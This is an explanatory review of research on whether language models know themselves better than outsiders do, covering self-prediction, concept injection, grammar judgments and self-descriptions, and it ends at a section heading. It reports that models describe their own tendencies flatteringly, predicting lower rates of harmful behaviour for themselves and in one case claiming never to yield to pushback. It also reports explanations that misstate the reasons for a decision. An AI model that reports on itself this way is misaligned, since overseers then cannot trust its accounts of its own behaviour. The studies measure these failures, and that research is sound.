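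The questions were hypothetical. One gave the model a prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the output rather than the output itself, because a model could produce the output by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt. Other questions asked whether a number would be odd or even, or whether a choice would favour wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

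Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of prompt, and the test used six other kinds with the same properties. Training shifts a model's behaviour slightly, so the researchers first trained M1 to predict itself and then trained M2 on the answers of the *trained* M1. This should favour M2, if anything. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
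|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

The crossed formula gives a self-advantage of (48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6) / 2, or about 14.8 points. The two models predicted about equally well overall, even though OpenAI's GPT-4o was generally more capable.

More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-4 also predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by about 13 points. GPT-3.5 led by only 0.8 points, and had no lead on the kinds of prompt used in training. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to produce an answer internally and then extract a property from it.

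A second result is harder to explain by memorised facts. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also gave reasonable probabilities to their less likely ones. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated prediction of the second character gives "a" a 70% probability. On questions like this, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it trained on its own answers. The improvement was far smaller when GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers or Llama trained on GPT-4o's. However, Llama had no clear calibration advantage on two of the other properties.

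### Do the predictions follow a change in behaviour?

If a model trained to predict itself works out what it would say, its predictions should change when its behaviour does. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where the fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

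Fine-tuning can also make a model more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. To control for this, the researchers chose test prompts for which the most common answer was equally common before and after fine-tuning. The predictions still fitted the new behaviour better than the old, though the effect was again weak in GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers tended to destroy the model's ability to predict itself, so the link between behaviour and prediction is fairly fragile. Guo and colleagues later found a similar link in the hint task.

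Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the mechanism. The model would first compute the continuation ("Fuji") in its middle layers and then find that word's second character in later layers. They didn't look inside the models to check this, but the models' failures fit it well. A model can plausibly compute one word internally before replying, but not a 500-word story. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the name of a story's main character, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a response.

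### Why later papers cite the result in opposite directions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Looking Inward* as evidence for privileged self-knowledge, while *Would this change your answer?* cites it for finding no privileged access in the hint setting. Both citations are accurate because they refer to different experiments in *Looking Inward*.

The main experiment found that models had an advantage of about 15 points in predicting themselves. Binder and colleagues report no such advantage in a further experiment, which trained models to predict whether they would give in to pressure. Some questions asked whether the model would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?". Llama-3.1-70B predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Other questions added an opinion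 to an exam question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, and asked whether the model would have answered differently without it. The paper gives no accuracies for these.

This evidence is weaker than the main result. Figures are published for only one target, so the crossed formula can't be applied, and GPT-4o's 2-point lead could reflect greater general skill. An appendix also lists both kinds of question among those on which most models did no better than guessing the most common answer, which is hard to reconcile with the 74.5%. However, the second kind is almost the same as the hint task in which Li and colleagues found a self-advantage.

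### Predicting behaviour on everyday prompts

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, tested a much wider range of behaviour. Its pipeline runs a target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt and reruns the target to see which edits change that behaviour.

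In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had evidently based its answer on the original names rather than on the function's arithmetic.

Each such experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible too, because the investigator thought them worth testing. A predictor reads the original prompt and the target's response, then answers yes or no to whether the claim is true.

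To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 claims about Qwen and, separately, on 23,944 claims about Llama. They tested the four predictors on about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. With this many claims, the standard error of each accuracy is a little over 1 percentage point, so the test would very probably have detected a 10-point advantage but could easily have missed one of 1 or 2 points.

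All four predictors matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no training on either target and was given only the same text. A general understanding of how language models behave therefore helps a lot on these claims.

Decoded activations didn't help either. The researchers let Opus 4.8 question an activation oracle for Gemma-3-27B, read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, or look up SAE features before judging each claim. Opus's AUC was 81.4 without any tool and 80.8 to 81.2 with one. The tools' outputs often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions presented one as the cause of the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims examined. Even a decoder that starts as a copy of the target may therefore reveal little about why the target behaves as it does.

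### Why the hint task gave a different answer

Li and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models and found a clear self-advantage. *Would this change your answer?* describes the reason as uncertain, and suggests that such effects may be fragile or that a varied set of questions needs more training data. On the second view, both models must first learn roughly how the target behaves before one of them can benefit from private information. This first stage is short in the narrow hint task.

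The tests also differ in what the predictor sees and has to produce.

| Test | Does the predictor see the target's answer? | What it predicts | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, main test | No | A property of a short answer | 14.8 points |
| Li and colleagues, hint removal | No | The answer without the hint | About 16 points |
| Binder and colleagues, opinion hints | Yes | Whether the answer would change | None (no figures) |
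| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Yes | Whether the answer will change | −2 points, one target only |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Yes | Whether an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs | None |

In the two tests that show an advantage, the predictor has to produce the target's answer, and a copy of the target can do that by answering the question. In the other three tests, the predictor can read the target's output and only has to answer yes or no.

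Seeing the target's answer helps other models a great deal. Suppose the question asks for the first US president, a hint points to Jefferson, and the target answers "Jefferson". Any competent model can guess that the target would have said "Washington" without the hint. A copy of the target should still have an advantage on hard questions, where it is unclear what the target would have said without the hint, but these may be a minority.

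The same study's results on hinted exam questions support this. The hints pointed to a random option, which was sometimes correct, and the predictor saw the target's answer. The published error rates imply that Qwen3-8B, after training on claims about itself, was right roughly 65% of the time about whether the hint mattered. Opus 4.8 was right 83% of the time with no such training, presumably because it could often tell whether the target's answer was correct. On posts asking whether someone had behaved badly, where there is no answer to look up, the trained Qwen did better than Opus, at about 87% to 78%.

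Redoing the task is also much harder for a copy in the everyday tests. The hint task requires only a one-letter answer. But to judge the claim about randomNum, the copy would have to imagine the edited script, compose a long explanation of it and check whether the explanation gets the range wrong before answering yes or no. It would also have to estimate how often this happens across many samples. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, trained models also failed to predict their own long responses.

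The choice of test claims may also have put the copy at a disadvantage. The researchers used judge models to remove claims about unstable behaviour, such as the claim that a small change to the prompt would rename a story's heroine from "Sarah" to "Anna". This was reasonable, since nobody could be expected to explain such changes, but arbitrary habits like these are where a model might have information about itself that an outsider can't infer. The researchers report that their conclusions hold without the filters.

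These differences seem sufficient to explain the conflict, though no experiment has tested them separately. The opinion-hint test is the most informative comparison because it is as narrow as Li and colleagues' task and still showed no advantage. If that result is reliable, a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with the target's answer visible. If the self-advantage then shrank to a few points, most of it must have come from working out that answer.

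### Judgements of grammar

Training may create an ability that models otherwise lack. Before training, the models in Binder and colleagues' study predicted themselves little better than a guess at the most common answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a self-advantage in 21 open models without any training, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. (This paper is separate from the one in which Song, Lederman and colleagues define privileged access.)

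They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model's own preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and measured how strongly its answer favoured S₁ (ΔMeta). If model A has privileged access to its own sense of grammar, its ΔMeta should correlate better with its own ΔDirect than with model B's, even when B is almost identical to A.

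The last condition matters because similar models will have similar preferences anyway. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. They also measured how similar each pair of models was by correlating their ΔDirect values.

Models answered the grammar questions well, but their answers were only weakly related to their own probabilities. On a set of 294 sentence pairs that leaves out those on which nearly all models agree, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25. It was no higher within a model than between two versions with different random starts, or between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. It was significantly lower only between unrelated models, by 0.03. After adjusting for how similar the models were, the correlation within a model was slightly lower than expected,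 but this could be because the relationship between similarity and correlation isn't linear.

A simpler task, choosing the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same result. Some of this evidence is weak because the models answered almost at random on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which were two of the four kinds of text.

Song and colleagues object that *Looking Inward* didn't control for how similar its models were. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly only because the two models are very different, and a near twin of Llama might do as well as Llama itself. The criticism is fair, and a near twin did match the copy when Li and colleagues tested feature descriptions. But Guo and colleagues' changed version of Qwen3-8B predicted itself better than a near twin did, so similarity doesn't always remove the advantage.

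The null result on grammar is also limited because the study's questions are about English, not the model. A model might be able to identify which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability and still answer, correctly, that the other is better English. The study shows that linguists shouldn't treat a model's judgments about grammar as reports of the probabilities it uses to write. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could report those probabilities if trained to.

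### Guessing one's own temperature

Other researchers have asked models about a setting that affects their output. Before a model chooses each token, it gives every candidate i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores to probabilities with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely candidate, and at a high one its text becomes erratic. Comsa and Shanahan argued that a model shows a minimal kind of introspection when it correctly infers its temperature from text it has just written. Song, Lederman and colleagues tested the idea and found that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

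The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network has no direct record of it. The only evidence is in the text, which any reader can see. A model could still have an advantage, because it could check the text for words to which it assigns a low probability, whereas an outsider would have to estimate the writer's probabilities. The absence of an advantage therefore suggests that models don't do this, or don't do it well.

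### Self-descriptions that fit any AI assistant

People who ask a model how it would behave usually want to know about tendencies, such as how often it would lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' descriptions of their own tendencies on nine sets of behavioural tests. It covered twelve target models from six labs, counting versions with and without reasoning separately.

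Each set of tests is divided into conditions. In the one on giving in to pushback, a condition is an exam subject, and the behaviour is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts this rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. The averages over models and tests were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the target's behaviour |
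|---|---|
| The target on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The target on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The target on AI agents in general, shown the same items | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models said about themselves, shown the same items | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

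When the model could see the items, asking about the model itself worked no better than asking about "capable AI agents in general", since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the range of chance. Other models' self-descriptions did better than both, but that comparison is slightly unfair because averaging several answers removes some of the noise. A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and then with each other model's behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, a self-advantage of 0.02.

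Perhaps models behave so similarly that there is little for them to know about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour, and c is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the measurement noise. The share was only about 0.04 for exam performance, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. It reached about 0.97 on tests of whether a model follows company policy while using tools, which left plenty of model-specific behaviour to predict. But those tests are also the hardest to predict, because they involve long interactions and the model received only the opening.

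Models also had no advantage in predicting from their own history. When they saw their measured rates on other conditions, their predictions reached a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record.

Asking a model about itself did consistently make the answer more flattering. For behaviour where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. A developer who can't measure a behaviour directly would therefore get an equally accurate and less biased answer by asking about AI agents in general.

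Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its own answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. Blandfort and Pawar didn't train an outside model on the same examples, so the experiment confirms that models can learn the task but doesn't test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. The training hardly helped the models describe their tendencies. The correlation for Llama's self-reports went from 0.18 to 0.19.

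Their tentative explanation is that a model computes its answer to a prompt while reading that prompt, so training only has to teach it to report something already in its activations. But how often the model gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations depends on its weights as a whole, and no single run computes that rate. This would explain why self-simulation works for one short answer but not for a general tendency. They haven't tested this explanation, though they suggest training a probe to look for such rates in the activations.

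### Explanations that help predict decisions

The best evidence for a self-advantage without special training comes from models' explanations of particular decisions. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions from seven data sets. A model might read about a patient's age, chest pain and test results, then decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. The researchers then chose another case from the same data that differed in at most two features and had the model decide it separately.

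A second model, the predictor, has to guess the decision in the second case. It knows the first case and the decision, and makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes, which they call the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%.

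Any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision in the first case. They used only the three best models in each family, and predictors from outside both families.

| Target family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
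| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

All five families have an advantage, averaging 2.8 points. Each family is both a target and a source of outside explanations, so differences in general skill should largely cancel out, as they do in the crossed formula.

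The effect is small, though. Explanations from other model families were 88 to 95% as useful as the target's own. If the predictor is wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, a difference of 3 points in NSG changes its accuracy by less than 1 point. In 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation also led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

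Part of the advantage may come from written reasoning. Four of the families reason in text before they answer, and a model can draw on this text when it explains itself. An outsider that read the same text might explain the decision just as well, so this part of the advantage wouldn't count as privileged access under definitions that give the outsider the target's outputs. Mayne and colleagues cite Gemma 3, the only family that doesn't reason first, as evidence that something else also contributes.

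Gemma's advantage is the smallest, at 1.7 points, compared with an average of 3.1 for the other four families. This difference suggests that reasoning could account for a little under half of the advantage in those four. But Gemma is the only family without reasoning, and its interval overlaps with those of all the others except GPT-5. The researchers also varied whether the models gave the answer or the explanation first. When Gemma explained first, its explanation could influence its decision in the same way as a reasoning trace.

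A more basic limit of the comparison is that the outside model was explaining its own decision, which happened to match the target's. It hadn't trained on the target's behaviour or tried to work out which features affect the target's decisions. The result shows that models weigh the features of a case somewhat differently, and that their explanations reflect some of these differences. An outsider that had studied a few thousand of the target's decisions might explain them at least as well as the target does, as the outside analyst did with the behavioural records in *Strangers to Themselves*.

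## Would a self-advantage amount to introspection?

A self-advantage in decoding wouldn't by itself show that a model introspects. The least demanding definitions of introspection require only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state cause the description, and a good self-decoder nearly meets them. The most demanding definitions also require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Decoding experiments don't test for such a representation, though experiments that alter a model's activations and then ask the model about the change come closer. Some models can detect that something has changed, but a mechanism that merely reacts to unusual activity could explain most of the results.

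### Using a state and representing it

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which they take to mean that the report depends on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is that the report comes from a second-order representation, such as "I guessed that answer".

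Every computation in a language model uses its activations, so using them can't be enough for introspection. A model uses its own activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Singh and colleagues compare this with programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A program that supports reflection can also obtain a description of those values, such as a variable's data type, and act on that description. A model meets the second condition if it ever does this with its activations.

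Accurate reports can't settle whether a model is introspecting. Suppose that tampering makes a model's activation vectors longer, and that the model outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length passes a threshold. Its reports could be very reliable, but the model would only be linking vector length to a fixed sentence.

Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would be stronger, though still not conclusive. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes in the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate what the state represents from the cue that usually triggers it. If that cue is vector length, they could test long vectors without tampering, and tampering that leaves the length unchanged.

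The decoding experiments provide none of this. In the feature experiment, the decoder did not have to represent the vector as its own state, and Llama-3-8B did equally well with vectors from another model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey makes a similar point about SelfIE and Patchscopes, the untrained methods that insert an activation into a prompt. He writes that they use a model's access to its internal states, but in a sense "trick" the model into analysing those states without being aware of it.

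### Definitions that ask for less

Singh and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only sense of "introspection". Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they apply to others, or that they answer "do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. The two conditions apply to a stronger idea, that a model has a dedicated capacity for inspecting its own states.

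Lindsey uses four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also internally represent the fact about its own state, not just output the state's content. This last criterion is close to the second-order condition, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for it.

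Li's MIT essay omits the last criterion because it has no obvious practical benefit for interpretability. The essay proposes a research programme called introspective interpretability, in which a model explains its own workings to its users. For example, an introspective model whose diagnosis followed the user's guess, even though the symptoms pointed elsewhere, would say that the guess had influenced it. Li wants explanations to change when behaviour changes, and also wants behaviour to change when explanations do, so training the model to say that it ignores users' guesses should make it ignore them.

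Li expects a model that explains itself to need fewer examples than an outside explainer. It might also combine self-explanation with its other abilities and answer kinds of questions it never trained on. Users could ask follow-up questions in the same chat, or tell the model to stop taking a patient's gender into account. Li worries about whether learning to explain itself would interfere with a model's general abilities, and about how to stop it from learning obvious rules of thumb instead.

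The copy's large lead over Qwen when labels are scarce supports the claim about examples, though a closely related model might do as well. The other benefits are mostly untested. Li also argues that introspective methods are by definition better than outside explainers of the same scale. This is true only because the essay's definition requires an introspective method to outperform them, so a developer can't use it to predict whether self-explanation will do better on a particular task.

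Accurate explanations that are easy to obtain are useful whatever mechanism produces them, so the programme can succeed without second-order representations. The mechanism matters more for predicting where the explanations will fail. A model that reacts to a few familiar cues may give good reports in testing but bad ones in a new situation.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models by injecting concepts into their activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream while the model read the question and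 answered it.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model with a strong "bread" vector in its activations will soon write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models generally did worse. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

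The injected vectors didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, which is evidence against the explanation that they just make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims a detection so that it can talk about the concept. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

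In a different experiment, Lindsey had the model read an unrelated sentence and fixed its reply in advance as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say this, the model usually said that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, it more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. This is some evidence that the model uses information about its earlier states for a further purpose, in this case to judge whether a reply was its own, although it could be checking only whether the word fits what came before.

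The text is the same with and without an injection, so an observer who sees only the prompt can't tell whether there was one. Singh and colleagues accept that this meets their first condition, but they disagree about what the model is detecting.

### Tampering, or just something odd?

In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with about twenty sentences such as "You are obsessed with [concept]." They used open models because they couldn't inject vectors into Claude.

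When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, the models often reported an injection on gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5% of gaslight trials but only 10.9% of real injections. With a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance in the main version of the test. With a second wording, it gave these answers, in per cent:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
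|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama reported some kind of manipulation on 78% of injection trials and 34% of control trials, so it did detect a difference. But it attributed the manipulation to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports probably reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

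The result is less damaging than it looks, because Llama may have had trouble with the task itself. It chose "manipulated prompt" only 28% of the time on the gaslight trials, though a model could identify these just by reading the prompt. A stronger model might tell the two conditions apart, but Singh and colleagues point out that even this wouldn't demonstrate a second-order representation, because a model could learn to recognise the signs of each manipulation.

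In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) responded with a task that doesn't depend on a yes-or-no answer. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or do nothing, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Only the first word of the reply counts, so the model can't base its answer on text it has already written.

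Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% expected from random guessing. They correctly answered "none" on 89%, 63% and 88% of the other trials.

The length rule that Singh and colleagues imagined would work very well here. If h is the original activation, v a concept vector of length 1 and α the strength, the altered activation has length

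‖h + α‖h‖v‖ ≥ (α − 1)‖h‖

Injection at strengths of 3 to 6 makes the activation between two and seven times its normal length, but the models evidently don't use this length to detect injections. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length, the models named the right position at most 7% of the time and reported injections no more often than when there was no vector.

This control is also evidence against a general representation of "my processing is abnormal", which should also respond to random disturbances. The models seem sensitive to certain directions. Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, so the scores don't show how well models detect concepts in general.

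Zou and colleagues consider anomaly detection compatible with introspection. In their view, a report of an internal change is introspective if it depends on the change, stays internal and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. To test the last condition, they examined attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. They found that 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two later "router" heads affect which position it names. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the model answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the position.

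The information about the position doesn't pass straight into the answer, but a two-stage process doesn't show that either stage represents the system's own state. A burglar alarm, for example, can have one part that determines whether it rings and another that shows which door has opened.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

A model that detects an injection often can't identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly identified the concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of the wrong concepts it named were "apple."

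If the models had partial access to the content of their activations, their wrong guesses should resemble the right answer, such as "violin" for "trumpet". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was.

They also changed the model's earlier reply in the prompt from "Ok." to the injected concept, such as "Bread." At the layer where this helped Qwen most, correct identifications rose from 6% to 24%. The largest gain in detection was from 23% to 34%. Without an injection, the word alone never caused a false alarm. This suggests that the model detects an anomaly through one process and identifies it through another, which uses any available clues.

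Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, an injection made Qwen say yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but a detection rate is hard to interpret without such comparisons.

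Decoding requires identification as well as detection, because a decoder has to say what a vector means. These models identify vectors badly when they report on their own run. After training, though, the same kind of model can describe concept-like vectors fairly well when someone places them in its prompt. Good self-decoding is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can report its own current state.

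Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how detection works in Gemma-3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond to a change in a particular direction. Together they suppress a smaller set of later "gate" features, which by default push the model towards answering no. Resetting the most important gates to their normal values reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

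A single "yes" direction doesn't fully explain how the model detects injected concepts. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors, then the negative of that difference. For 23% of the pairs, the model detected both injections, though a single direction could explain only one of them.

The ability also depends on how developers train the model after pre-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection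 strength rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%.

Singh and colleagues ask for evidence about mechanisms and cite this study as a first step. The circuit is far more elaborate than a rule about length. But a large bank of detectors, each responding to one direction and all able to switch off a default "no", would behave much the same way. To show that the gates represent the model's own condition, researchers would also need evidence that other processes use them, for example to lower the model's confidence while something is disturbing its activations.

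### Labels that come from a model's own activations

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compute a label from the model's activations and ask the model to predict it. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama read short sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups by the strength of Llama's activations along some direction. They then showed Llama labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Llama did better than chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

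Singh and colleagues object that a model may also be able to infer the labels from the text. If the direction separates moral from immoral actions, a model can sort the sentences by their morality without decoding its activations. They therefore computed a direction from randomly shuffled moral labels, so it no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. Llama's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

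They also tested the direction along which the activations vary most. A simple classifier predicted these labels as well as Llama did, although it saw only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them.

A 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues has the same problem. Its labels describe how strongly a model's activations favour an answer it remembers, such as "Paris", or a conflicting answer in the prompt, such as "Rome". Each has three possible labels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

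| Model and answer | Model's own prediction | Classifier on the embeddings of two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, remembered answer | 46% | 49–50% |
| Llama-3-70B, conflicting answer | 54% | 55–57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, remembered answer | 48% | 55–57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, conflicting answer | 42% | 48–50% |

The classifier received only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "Paris" and "Rome". Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties, like how common each name is.

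The classifier has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from about 450 examples, while the model saw only 30. We therefore can't tell from the comparison which method the model used. But this difference doesn't restore support for the original claim, because the text is still enough to predict the labels.

The control also does not test against an outsider, because the classifier uses the target model's own embeddings, which may contain information about how well that model knows each name. A stricter control would give the classifier another model's embeddings, much as the correctness experiments compared probes on two models' activations. If those embeddings worked equally well, that would show the labels are public.

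### Reporting preferences learned in training

Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 people, each choosing between things such as flats or refrigerators. Each option had five numerical attributes, and each person's taste was a set of five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. A person might care a great deal about ceiling height and dislike a large balcony. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on examples of the choices without giving them the weights.

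The models then made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, without this training, guessed the weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about people's tastes did not help them.

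Training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for tastes that this second round of training hadn't covered. It also helped the models report preferences they already had, in areas that none of the training had covered. The correlation for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This makes it unlikely that the models had only memorised answers about particular people.

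Whether the models have privileged access depends on what an outsider is allowed to do. An outsider who sees only the question can't know the random weights, but one who can ask the model to make many choices can estimate them with a standard regression, as the researchers did. Collecting those choices takes many runs of the model, while a report takes one, so the report might still be the better source under Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition, which compares the model only with methods that take no more computation.

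Plunkett and colleagues recognise that their experiment doesn't meet the second-order condition. During training, a model might store a fact such as "I care about ceiling height" and later retrieve it without observing how it makes a decision. The result is still encouraging for Li's programme, because a model that can accurately state its preferences is useful even if it retrieves them from memory. The accurate reports also contrast with the poor self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves*, possibly because five numerical weights are much simpler to learn and report than how often a model gives in to pressure.

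### A test with both controls

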